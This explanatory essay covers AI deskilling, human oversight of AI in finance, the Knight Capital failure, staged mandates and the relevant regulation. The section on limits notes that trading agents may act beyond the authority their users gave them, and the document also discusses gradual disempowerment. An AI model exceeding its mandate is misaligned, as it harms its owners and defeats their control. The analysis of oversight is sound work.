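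Adding a penalty for delegating moves the boundary the other way. If the person counts an extra loss of 0.21 for each delegated task, a machine with a skill of 0.8 is no more attractive to them than one with a skill of 0.5, and the saddle point returns to 1/3.

In this model, if a person gives up the machine completely, their skill always climbs back towards 1. Getting from 0.05 to 0.5 takes nearly three times as long as getting from 0.3 to 0.5, and until the person catches up, they do worse than the machine would have. The exact ratio depends on the form of the equations, which Huang and Vishnoi chose for mathematical convenience and don't present as a description of how people learn.

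### If practice doesn't make perfect

In the model, anyone who starts out worse than the machine eventually does worse than if they had never used it. This result depends on the assumption that practice leads to perfect skill. Investment feedback is too noisy for that, so someone who picks shares for twenty years may have learned very little.

Suppose instead that practice can raise skill only to a ceiling c, so that the practice term becomes (1 − p)(c − θ). If the ceiling is below the machine's skill, the high-skill outcome disappears, and everyone who delegates at all ends up delegating everything. They are also better off for it. For example, with a ceiling of 0.3 and a machine skill of 0.5, the average loss is 0.49 for a fully practised person and 0.25 for the machine. If the ceiling is a little above the machine's skill, say 0.6, both outcomes remain possible, but the saddle point drops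 from 1/3 to 1/11.

If the machine stays better than its owner could ever become, losing skill need not hurt average results. But the owner loses the ability to check the machine, which matters when the market changes, the developer replaces the model or the machine misreads an instruction. Watching the machine work preserves some of this ability. In one of Huang and Vishnoi's extensions, a person who delegates everything and studies the output keeps a skill of βa/(β + Δ), where β is the strength of learning by watching, a is the machine's skill and Δ is the strength of decay. With β = 1, a = 0.8 and Δ = 2, the person's skill is 0.27, which is probably too low to catch many of the machine's mistakes.

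If owners overrate the machine, the region that ends in lost skill grows just as it would with a better machine, but the results don't improve. An owner who mistakes a machine with a skill of 0.5 for one with 0.8 faces the lower boundary of the 0.8 machine, but the average loss is still 0.25 instead of 0.04.

The original model fits fraud investigation better than share-picking because investigators get quicker and clearer feedback. Practice should improve their skill considerably, and lack of practice could seriously weaken it.

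### Has anyone measured the loss?

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen American adults access to GPT-5 while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The gap may be inflated because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with access to the AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers.

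A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, used an unaided test at the start to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant. It was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. This comparison is weaker evidence because people chose how to use the AI, although the groups had scored about the same at the start.

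These sessions took about 15 minutes, and nobody earned more for a correct answer, so the results probably reflect missed practice and lower effort more than the loss of an existing skill. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, cites a similar result from high-school mathematics. Unrestricted use of a chatbot improved students' practice scores but could lower their scores when they later worked without it. A version designed as a tutor avoided much of this harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that this kind of safeguarded help can prevent losses but hasn't yet made people better than those who never had AI.

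Other experiments have less clear results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. But those who asked may already have been weaker at the puzzles. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who had played a game with AI help later played it alone about as well, on average, as people who had not, with no reliable difference between the groups. Among 97 participants, those who did better with help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31).

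The best-known evidence from working professionals comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI. The study covered 1,443 examinations, and a drop this large would rarely occur by chance.

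Something other than lost skill may have caused the drop in detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the published objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

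| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group did detectably better or worse after AI than before it. The AI had not detectably helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. Their results are compatible with anything from 24% lower to 12% higher odds of finding a polyp, so a modest loss remains possible. The inexperienced doctors were still learning their job, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

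None of these measurements comes from finance. Sisodia, whose review covers research up to October 2026, lists as an open question whether AI speeds up or slows down the development of independent judgment in junior finance staff. It could speed it up, since a large study of customer-support workers that Sisodia cites found that novices gained the most from an AI assistant, partly because it passed on the habits of stronger colleagues. But it could also slow it down, because novices learn by doing the tasks that the assistant takes over.

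### Nobody knows how a person would have done

In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, the person always knows how well they would do alone. Real owners can learn this only from decisions that people still make. Suppose a firm makes 100 similar decisions a year and wants to compare its staff with its machine. If each makes 50, the standard error of the difference between their average results is 0.2 times the standard deviation of a single result. If the staff make only five and the machine 95, it is 0.46 times, and the firm needs more than five times as many years to reach the same precision. If the staff make none, more years add no information about how well they would do.

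The few decisions left to people are also unlikely to be typical. A loan officer who sees only the applicants that the model couldn't classify will probably have a higher default rate than the model, even if the officer is the better judge. Managers who compare the two rates would conclude that the officer should decide even fewer cases.

Huang and Vishnoi propose measuring human skill with independent work or randomly chosen test tasks. A bank could randomly assign some ordinary applicants to its officers. If the officers approved 200 of them and the machine approved about 10,000, the bank would probably notice a 5-point difference in default rates, which is about 3.2 standard errors. A 1-point difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. The test also assumes that the officers are still in practice.

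People can't reliably judge how well they would do without AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment, participants' results with AI overstated how well they later did alone. In the game experiment, people who had used AI rated their unaided play as more successful than those who hadn't, although they did not play reliably better. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed the same participants three times, reports that they became less confident in checking AI answers, even to problems they had once felt sure about. The study measured confidence, not skill, but an owner who doubts their ability to check an AI's answers may stop trying.

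This mechanism is weaker for investors, because they still have a useful comparison when no human stock-pickers remain. Index fund returns are published daily, so an agent's owner can always check whether it has beaten the market. Lenders have nothing quite as good. Even if a lender keeps running an old scoring formula for comparison, its records can't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

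### Letting the fallback go

Suppose a lender spends $400,000 a year to keep four experienced credit officers in case its scoring model fails, and a failure would cost $5 million more without them. Keeping them is worth the money if the yearly chance of a failure is above 8%. After several good years, managers may put the chance at 2%, which makes the officers look like a waste of $300,000 a year. Letting them go is sensible if 2% is right. But if the good years were luck, or the model has never been tested in a recession, the lender has given up its fallback on weak evidence, and its accounts will show the saving long before any loss.

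Hiring replacements later may not restore what the lender had. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, uses the term "capability debris" for the judgment and expertise that an organisation loses by relying on a system. Once the system is gone, the organisation may be short of skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in human decisions. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automating routine work deprives people of the practice they need for when they have to step in.

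A firm can also shrink its human fallback without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. If it takes ten years to train a senior credit officer and a bank stops recruiting trainees in 2027, the shortage begins in 2037, and trainees hired that year will not be ready until 2047. Sisodia cites Stanford payroll research in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%. Neither figure is specific to finance. A firm could also keep its trainees and give them harder work.

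*Insuring the Fallback* (2026) argues that insurance gives firms a reason to keep their human skills only if insurers inspect how people work with the AI. A firm that could manage without its AI is a better risk, but selling more AI liability cover without inspections doesn't distinguish firms that have kept their skills from firms that haven't.

It is uncertain how much decision-making financial firms have handed to AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which Sisodia cites, 55% of firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey is two years old, and it doesn't show whether the people still involved could have done the work alone.

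### Competitors who delegate

A firm that wants to keep its people in charge may not be able to afford it. Suppose human review of every trade costs a fund manager 0.2% of assets a year, or $200 for a client with $100,000. The client sees the fee, but not the rare disaster that review might prevent. If clients respond to fees as strongly as the investors in Mannheim did, a rival that drops human review and cuts its fee would probably win clients, even if its decisions are no better.

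*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument to society as a whole. It claims that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, which gives workers bargaining power and money to spend. If machines become better and cheaper at most tasks, firms that insist on close human oversight become less competitive than firms that don't. Firms and workers anticipate this, so they invest less in human skills before the machines are ready, which makes the machines more necessary when they arrive.

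A saver lets an agent choose funds because it is cheaper, the fund lets software choose companies, and the companies let software choose suppliers and staff. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, but together they could leave people with little influence over what their savings pay for, even if no one intends this. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay wealthy but steer less and less of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to afford basic needs. They also argue that a loss of influence in one area spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politics, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

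Some research outside finance supports the idea that delegation can spread even if people don't like it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups that acted through automated agents succeeded more often, and in a related evolutionary model, delegation was the most beneficial choice in the long run. Yet most participants said afterwards they would rather play for themselves, perhaps because the gains were very unequal.

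Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, and their argument depends on machines continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their paper and others like it, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, sometimes without stating it. If machines stopped improving while difficult cases still required people, firms would have to keep training those people.

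### Rights, exits and reversals

The most direct objection is that owners keep their legal rights. Investors can sell their stake in a fund however much it delegates, and a household can dismiss its agent without permission. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those rights depend on states that currently need their citizens. That is a serious point about the distant future, but it gives little reason to doubt that a saver in 2026 can close an account.

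Clients can also leave, although leaving is harder if an assistant has learned a lot about them, and it achieves little if every rival delegates in the same way. Savers have an unusually good alternative because even those who have lost all skill at picking shares can sell everything and buy an index fund. They can therefore take back authority over a portfolio without being able to do the machine's job, as long as a simple rule works nearly as well. A bank that switches off its credit model, by contrast, still needs a way to decide on thousands of applications the next morning.

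Some firms have reversed automation. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, then began recruiting people again in 2025 so that customers could always reach a human. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because of an AI voice bot, and withdrew the cuts within weeks. Both cases involved customer service rather than decisions about customers' money. Conditions also favoured reversal, since poor service shows up quickly in complaints and waiting times, a new agent can learn the job in months, and the Australian bank's employees could keep their roles.

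The American property company Zillow is a closer case, because it used algorithmic price forecasts to buy homes for resale. In November 2021, after the forecasts proved unreliable and it had overpaid for thousands of houses, Zillow announced that it would stop buying. It expected to write off more than $500 million and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow closed the business instead of returning the buying decisions to people.

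## Which forms of human oversight still work?

Zillow's managers did act on the bad forecasts, but too late. Oversight should let people step in earlier without doing all the work themselves. An owner can choose from six main forms and combine them:

| Form of oversight | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | How fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | Single errors a person can recognise | Errors that look plausible | Before any harm | Staff time, good decisions blocked |
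| Review of a sample | A rising error rate, repeated faults | Most single errors | Weeks | A little staff time |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Unusual patterns, such as a growing position | Anything quicker than the person watching | Minutes at best | People on watch, false alarms |
| Hard limits on positions and losses | Oversized orders, positions and losses | Bad decisions within the limits | At once | Good trades blocked |
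| Stop switch | Whatever someone has already noticed | Whatever nobody has noticed | Seconds after the decision to stop | Business halts, open positions remain |
| Periodic renewal of the mandate | Slow decline, authority that has crept up | Anything between two renewals | Months | Managers' time |

An agent that slowly fills a portfolio with similar technology shares may never place an order that looks wrong on its own. A person approving its trades one at a time would probably let them all through, and so would a cap on order size. Someone who looked at the whole portfolio once a month would see how concentrated it had become.

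### What is it worth to check every decision?

Suppose a person checks each of a machine's decisions before it takes effect and can block it. The average value of the check is

error rate × detection rate × loss avoided − share of good decisions wrongly blocked × gain lost

Say the machine is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each one caught saves 10. The reviewer also blocks 5% of the good decisions, at a cost of 1 each. Then review is worth

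0.02 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 = +0.07 per decision

Now the machine improves, and its error rate falls to 0.2%:

0.002 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.998 × 0.05 × 1 = −0.04 per decision

The reviewer is as good as before, but the review now loses money, even without counting the reviewer's wages. At these costs, an objection has to be right at least one time in eleven to be worth making. About one objection in five is right when the error rate is 2%, but only about one in 43 when it is 0.2%. The review starts to lose money when the error rate falls below about 0.8%.

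The answer changes if the remaining errors cost more than about 42 each, and they may well, because developers can find and fix common mistakes more easily than rare ones. If one remaining error in a hundred is a disaster and the others still cost 10, review pays when the disaster costs more than about 3,200. But a firm that makes 1,000 decisions a month would face one only about every four years. In a typical month, its managers would see one useful objection and 50 harmful ones, and they would probably stop the reviews.

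The detection rate may also fall. In Athey and colleagues' model of delegation, people make less effort as the machine improves, and there is some evidence of this outside finance. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) report in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* that Dell'Acqua found recruiters screened job applications worse when they trusted a high-performing AI too much. If detection in the example fell from 60% to 30%, the remaining errors would have to cost about 83 each for review to be worth its cost.

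Checking only the doubtful decisions can make review worthwhile again. If a warning system could pick out a tenth of the decisions that contained 70% of the errors, the error rate among them would be 1.4%, and each review would be worth about +0.03. Some banks already sort applications roughly this way. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, describes credit checks that use a traffic-light system and front-desk staff who forward applications to risk analysts when necessary. For AI agents, DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper by four UK regulators, proposes clear thresholds above which an agent must ask a person. A threshold based on the size of a transaction is safer than one based on the agent's own uncertainty estimate, because that estimate may be low even when the agent has misread an instruction.

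### Do reviewers notice the machine's mistakes?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 aviation study by Skitka and colleagues in which people followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A broker invites the same behaviour if its app requires one tap to approve a trade but a written reason to reject it.

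Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine relied on online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The other four all tested experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Studies that did find the bias in experts doing realistic work had much weaker evidence for it. This is encouraging for a bank with experienced credit officers, but less so for a saver approving an agent's trades, who has a stake in the result but often no expertise.

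Expert reviewers can also overrule an AI often without catching its bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany hiring or lending decisions to make, with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, whichever AI it came from. A manager who only counted their overrides would have concluded that they were thinking for themselves. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from this experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Part of the difficulty is that bias shows up across many decisions, and a reviewer who sees one refused applicant can seldom tell whether the machine would have approved the same person with a different name.

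Older research on courts reached similar conclusions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that Green and Chen gave people case files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions. A study by Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. A bank that measures its reviewers in the first month may therefore misjudge how they will behave in the second year.

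Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, proposes testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm. A bank could do this by planting known errors among the cases its staff review. If they caught 30 of 50, the bank would estimate a detection rate of 60%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. TechDispatch (2025), a European data protection paper, recommends giving reviewers enough time and training, and warns against keeping them mainly as someone to blame when the system fails. Both are proposals. Planting errors would cost a bank little and would also show whether extra time and training helped reviewers catch more of them.

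### When does overruling the machine help?

In lending, some algorithms clearly beat people working without them. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment with car loans, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters did much worse on risky and complicated ones. Firms that automate easy cases and send the hard ones to staff may therefore be giving people the loans where the algorithm has the biggest advantage.

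People also seem to add little when they have only the information the AI has. Yang and colleagues asked 27 bankers at one of Germany's largest savings banks to each review ten past personal loans and recommend whether to invest in them, using the same seven facts the AI had used. The bankers then saw the AI's risk rating and could change their recommendations. They could earn a €10 reward for accuracy both before and after seeing the rating. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). These figures imply that when the bankers disagreed with the AI, they were right slightly less than half the time.

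The bankers did have a clear effect on customers. In the second part of the study, 137 of the bank's customers made investment decisions, some of them for real money. Customers who learned that a banker had worked with the AI followed the advice more closely than those who got it from the AI alone. A follow-up experiment traced this mainly to emotional trust and found no sign that people thought the advice was better. Following the advice left customers better off in this case, but a banker's involvement would probably have made bad advice more persuasive too.

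Human review seems more useful when reviewers can gather new information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese small-business lender that let an AI decide alone from 2021 until mid-2023, when it brought loan officers back. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Across 18,490 loans handled by 24 officers in 2024, profit averaged 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI's recommendations. The extra 1,044 yuan probably more than covers the officer's time.

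That average includes many bad overrides. The officers' changes made about 43% of the loans less profitable, and the largest losses were about twice the size of the largest gains. Officers added more value when their notes recorded information the AI didn't have, such as the outlook for the business or whether relatives would help. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, when the loan was complex, and during peak hours or around holidays.

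The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Chen and colleagues had to estimate what each loan would have earned on the AI's terms, and they assumed that borrowers would have been just as likely to default. The officers also approved credit lines that were 27% larger on average, which accounted for most of the difference in profit. A less cautious AI might have earned some of that extra profit too.

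Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment with 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit. All of them used a machine's credit scores and recommended credit limits. Half also got a slider that let them raise or lower the limits using their own knowledge. The slider improved credit risk overall, but the gain came entirely from customers that were very hard to research because they were private companies with no public accounts and no social media. Where several sellers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks, though their later sales also rose. Costello is on the advisory board of the company that supplies the scores, but the mixed result does little to promote its product.

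Knowing the machine's reasons can also help. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, had people and an algorithm evaluate loan applications together, varying the amount of information and whether the algorithm's reasons were shown. The joint decisions were better than those of either alone. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the gain came from a small number of cases. Evaluators did best when they overruled the algorithm because its reasons seemed to contradict each other, but too much disagreement made the results worse. Showing the reasons helped people choose the right cases to overrule, though it did not make them disagree much more often. They approved good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, without approving significantly more bad ones.

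So a lender should probably choose cases for human review based more on what a person could find out than on how difficult the case looks. It also has to pay its reviewers sensibly. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly counting loan quality when it evaluated officers. Afterwards, local knowledge helped more and personal ties did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more damage.

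These results may not apply to trading. The closest evidence from trading is the three-week experiment in Pisa, where people who could override the algorithm traded worse than people who couldn't.

### What can a sample show?

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 automated decisions a month and staff check 500 of them, chosen at random. If 0.2% of the decisions are wrong, the sample will contain on average one of the month's 20 errors. If staff recognise 60% of the errors they see, they will find none in 55% of months. These checks are almost useless for preventing individual mistakes. But if a software update raised the error rate to 2%, staff would find about six errors in the next sample and know that something had changed.

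Random selection matters because staff who pick their own cases will mostly find the kinds of error they already expect. It also allows a fair comparison between checked and unchecked cases. *Second Opinions* uses data from LendingClub, a US consumer lender that randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles, those whom staff had checked paid significantly higher interest rates. The staff's adjustments also predicted later defaults better than the AI's prediction alone, so the staff had noticed risks the algorithm missed.

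This is good evidence that reviewing a sample can reveal weaknesses in a lending model. But the practice may be unfair, since two borrowers with the same profile could pay different rates because only one was selected for review. *Second Opinions* also suggests that some staff may have raised rates out of caution, either to protect themselves or because they were unsure about the AI. A lender that wants only to test its model could record the reviewers' judgments without applying them.

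### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million while processing 212 small customer orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, it installed new code for this program on eight servers, but a technician missed one of them, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test the old function again. The new code reused the old function's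 switch, so when the new orders arrived, they turned on the old function on the eighth server. Without the counter, it kept trading after orders were complete.

Knight had about an hour and a half of warning. From 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the fault, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the program made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

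Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in about one second, so no human could have enforced the limit by watching a screen.

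People could still have reduced the loss, which averaged about $10 million a minute. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading, then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated the old function there too.

The SEC's order identifies several cheap precautions that could have prevented this, such as having a second technician check the installation. Knight had also had a warning ten months earlier, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

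### Limits and stop switches

An AI agent connected to a market can go wrong as fast as Knight's program, which didn't learn and wasn't intelligent. Hard limits work at that speed if the software that passes on the orders enforces them. Ruppert, drawing on FINRA's oversight report for 2026, warns that agents may act beyond the authority their users gave or meant to give them. That is a reason to enforce limits outside the model as well as writing them into its instructions. Some brokers offer separate accounts that enforce such a limit on the total sum an agent can use. A saver might add a maximum order size, a maximum share of the account in any one company and a ban on borrowing.

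Loss limits are harder to set. If returns follow a normal distribution, an ordinary share portfolio with an average return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20% has about an even chance of falling 10% below its starting value at some point in the first year. A rule that closed the account at that point would shut down about half of the sound agents managing such portfolios, often just before prices recovered. A 30% limit would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 4%, but a bad agent could lose nearly a third of the money before the rule applied. A compromise is to block new purchases after a 10% loss until the owner has looked at the account. Neither kind of limit fully protects against a sudden crash, when prices can drop past the limit before anyone can sell.

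A stop switch needs someone with the authority to use it and a rule that says when. Knight's technicians had to diagnose a fault they had never seen while the firm lost millions a minute. A rule such as "disconnect if orders sent exceed orders received by 1%" would have let them disconnect without diagnosing it first, but according to the SEC's order, Knight had no control comparing the two. Stopping also has drawbacks, because customers' genuine orders wait and the firm still has to deal with the positions it already holds. Knight would have had some unwanted shares to sell even if it had stopped after a minute. A household that uses an AI agent should find out in advance whether switching it off also cancels its open orders.

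### Overseeing a system that learns

These controls all get harder to set when the system changes, because a limit or detection rate that suited last month's version may not suit this month's. It can help to record changes, run new tests, have people make some decisions independently, and set rules for widening or narrowing the machine's authority.

The record should cover anything that can alter a decision, including the model version, instructions, stored notes, permissions and limits. The evidence for this comes from failures, not experiments. At Knight, nobody knew that one server was running different code. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (CFA Institute, 2026), an opinion article, describes a researcher at the hedge fund firm Two Sigma who changed live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. A record wouldn't have prevented either failure unless somebody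 had compared it with what was supposed to be running.

A changed system should pass its tests again before it regains full authority, but serious financial errors can be too rare for a quick test to detect. If a lender wants to be 95% confident that serious errors affect fewer than 0.2% of decisions, it needs about 1,500 decisions in a row without one. If its reviewers recognise only 60% of errors, it needs about 2,500 in a row with none found. At 200 decisions a day, 2,500 decisions take two and a half working weeks, so a model that retrains every week would never finish its test. The lender can update the model less often, or accept more uncertainty and limit the model to smaller loans.

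Staff should also make some ordinary decisions before they see the AI's answer. The German bankers worked in this order, which let the researchers measure both the bankers' own judgment and how far the AI shifted it. A bank could do the same with the random test cases that Huang and Vishnoi propose. This is a reasonable precaution because people anchor strongly on numbers they have already seen, but the studies described here did not test whether it improves long-term oversight.

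The last measure is a *staged mandate*, in which the machine's authority grows or shrinks by rules that the owner fixes in advance. A lender's version might look like this:

| Stage | What the machine decides | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; staff compare its answers with their own | 2,500 cases without a serious error |
| 2 | Loans up to $5,000 | Six months without a step back |
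| 3 | Loans up to $25,000 | None; the mandate lapses after a year unless managers renew it |

The lender could move the machine back a stage whenever staff find three or more serious errors in a month's sample of 500. Serious errors should be ones that staff can see straight away, such as a misread income, because defaults take too long to appear. With an error rate of 0.2% and staff catching 60% of errors, this rule would move a sound machine back by mistake in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 2%, the rule would move the machine back within the month 94% of the time. If the error rate only doubled, the rule would take about eight months on average to do so. A larger sample would shorten that wait.

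Fixing the rules in advance makes it harder for managers to change them after a lucky quarter. The CFA Institute article warns of "governance drift", in which a firm widens a system's limits to avoid frequent overrides and never tightens them again. It recommends that investment committees regularly review how often an agent nears its limits and where people have overruled it. An expiry date also helps prevent drift, because the system's authority lapses unless someone renews it.

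Staged mandates are still a proposal. Simulations by Dixon and by Yan and colleagues suggest that moving authority back and forth can limit losses, but neither tested a scheme like this one in a working lender or fund. The rule also depends on reviewers being able to recognise errors. A sample would not reveal the risk of a rare, very large loss, so whoever renews an investment agent's mandate also has to examine its holdings.

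## What do financial rules require of the people in charge?

A saver can choose whether to limit a trading agent, but EU law requires investment firms to limit their algorithms. Rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom already require firms to take some of the precautions that Knight Capital lacked, such as automatic caps on orders. They seldom require a person to approve each decision. Nearly all of these rules apply to firms, so they mostly don't cover a private person who runs an agent at home.

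### Which machines do the rules cover?

The most detailed rules are about trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016 supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), usually called RTS 6, sets out how investment firms must test, limit and monitor trading algorithms. ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, explains how it interprets these rules in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

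Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. According to ESMA, this is true even if a trader approves every order before it goes out, because the computer has still chosen the details. That seems right, since approval is little use as a check if the trader hasn't read the order.

Software that only points out an opportunity is not covered if the execution isn't algorithmic either. RTS 6's testing rules also exempt algorithms that choose the investments but leave people to place the orders by hand. These algorithms may make the decision that matters most to the client. The exemption makes sense only because the testing rules exist to protect the market from faulty orders, not clients from bad investments.

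For lending, the main new law is the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. Most of its duties apply to a list of "high-risk" uses. In finance, the list covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their prices for life and health insurance. It leaves out fraud detection, loans to companies, investment advice and trading, although ESMA points out that the list is reviewed every year.

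The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, after delays to the technical standards and national bodies that firms need in order to comply. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a bank might keep an old scoring model outside the rules by avoiding significant changes to its design.

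In April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI (including language models) and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing fast. The guidance therefore covers a model that estimates an applicant's risk of default, but not an agent that uses the estimate to decide on the loan.

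Under the same footnote, each bank decides through its own risk management how to control such an agent. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that these tools still come under the expectations that apply to banks in general. Regulators can act against unsafe or unsound practices, and lending law entitles refused applicants to specific reasons for the refusal, whatever technology the bank used.

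The exclusion matters less than it may seem, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from the guidance. But the exclusion leaves banks without an official description of good practice for agents. The agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI, including agents, and in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

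FINRA holds that its existing rules for US brokers are technology-neutral and continue to apply when brokers use AI agents. Ruppert's observations on these agents, which FINRA published in January 2026, add no new requirements. The SEC's Market Access Rule, which Knight Capital broke in 2012, also still applies. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders against preset limits before sending them, whether a person or a program created them.

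The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the FCA's *MiFID RTS 6* confirms that it is part of UK law. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, proposed "sound practices" for AI in June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. Reuters describes them as non-binding. The board cannot make law, so they take effect only if national regulators or firms adopt them.

### Must a person be able to intervene?

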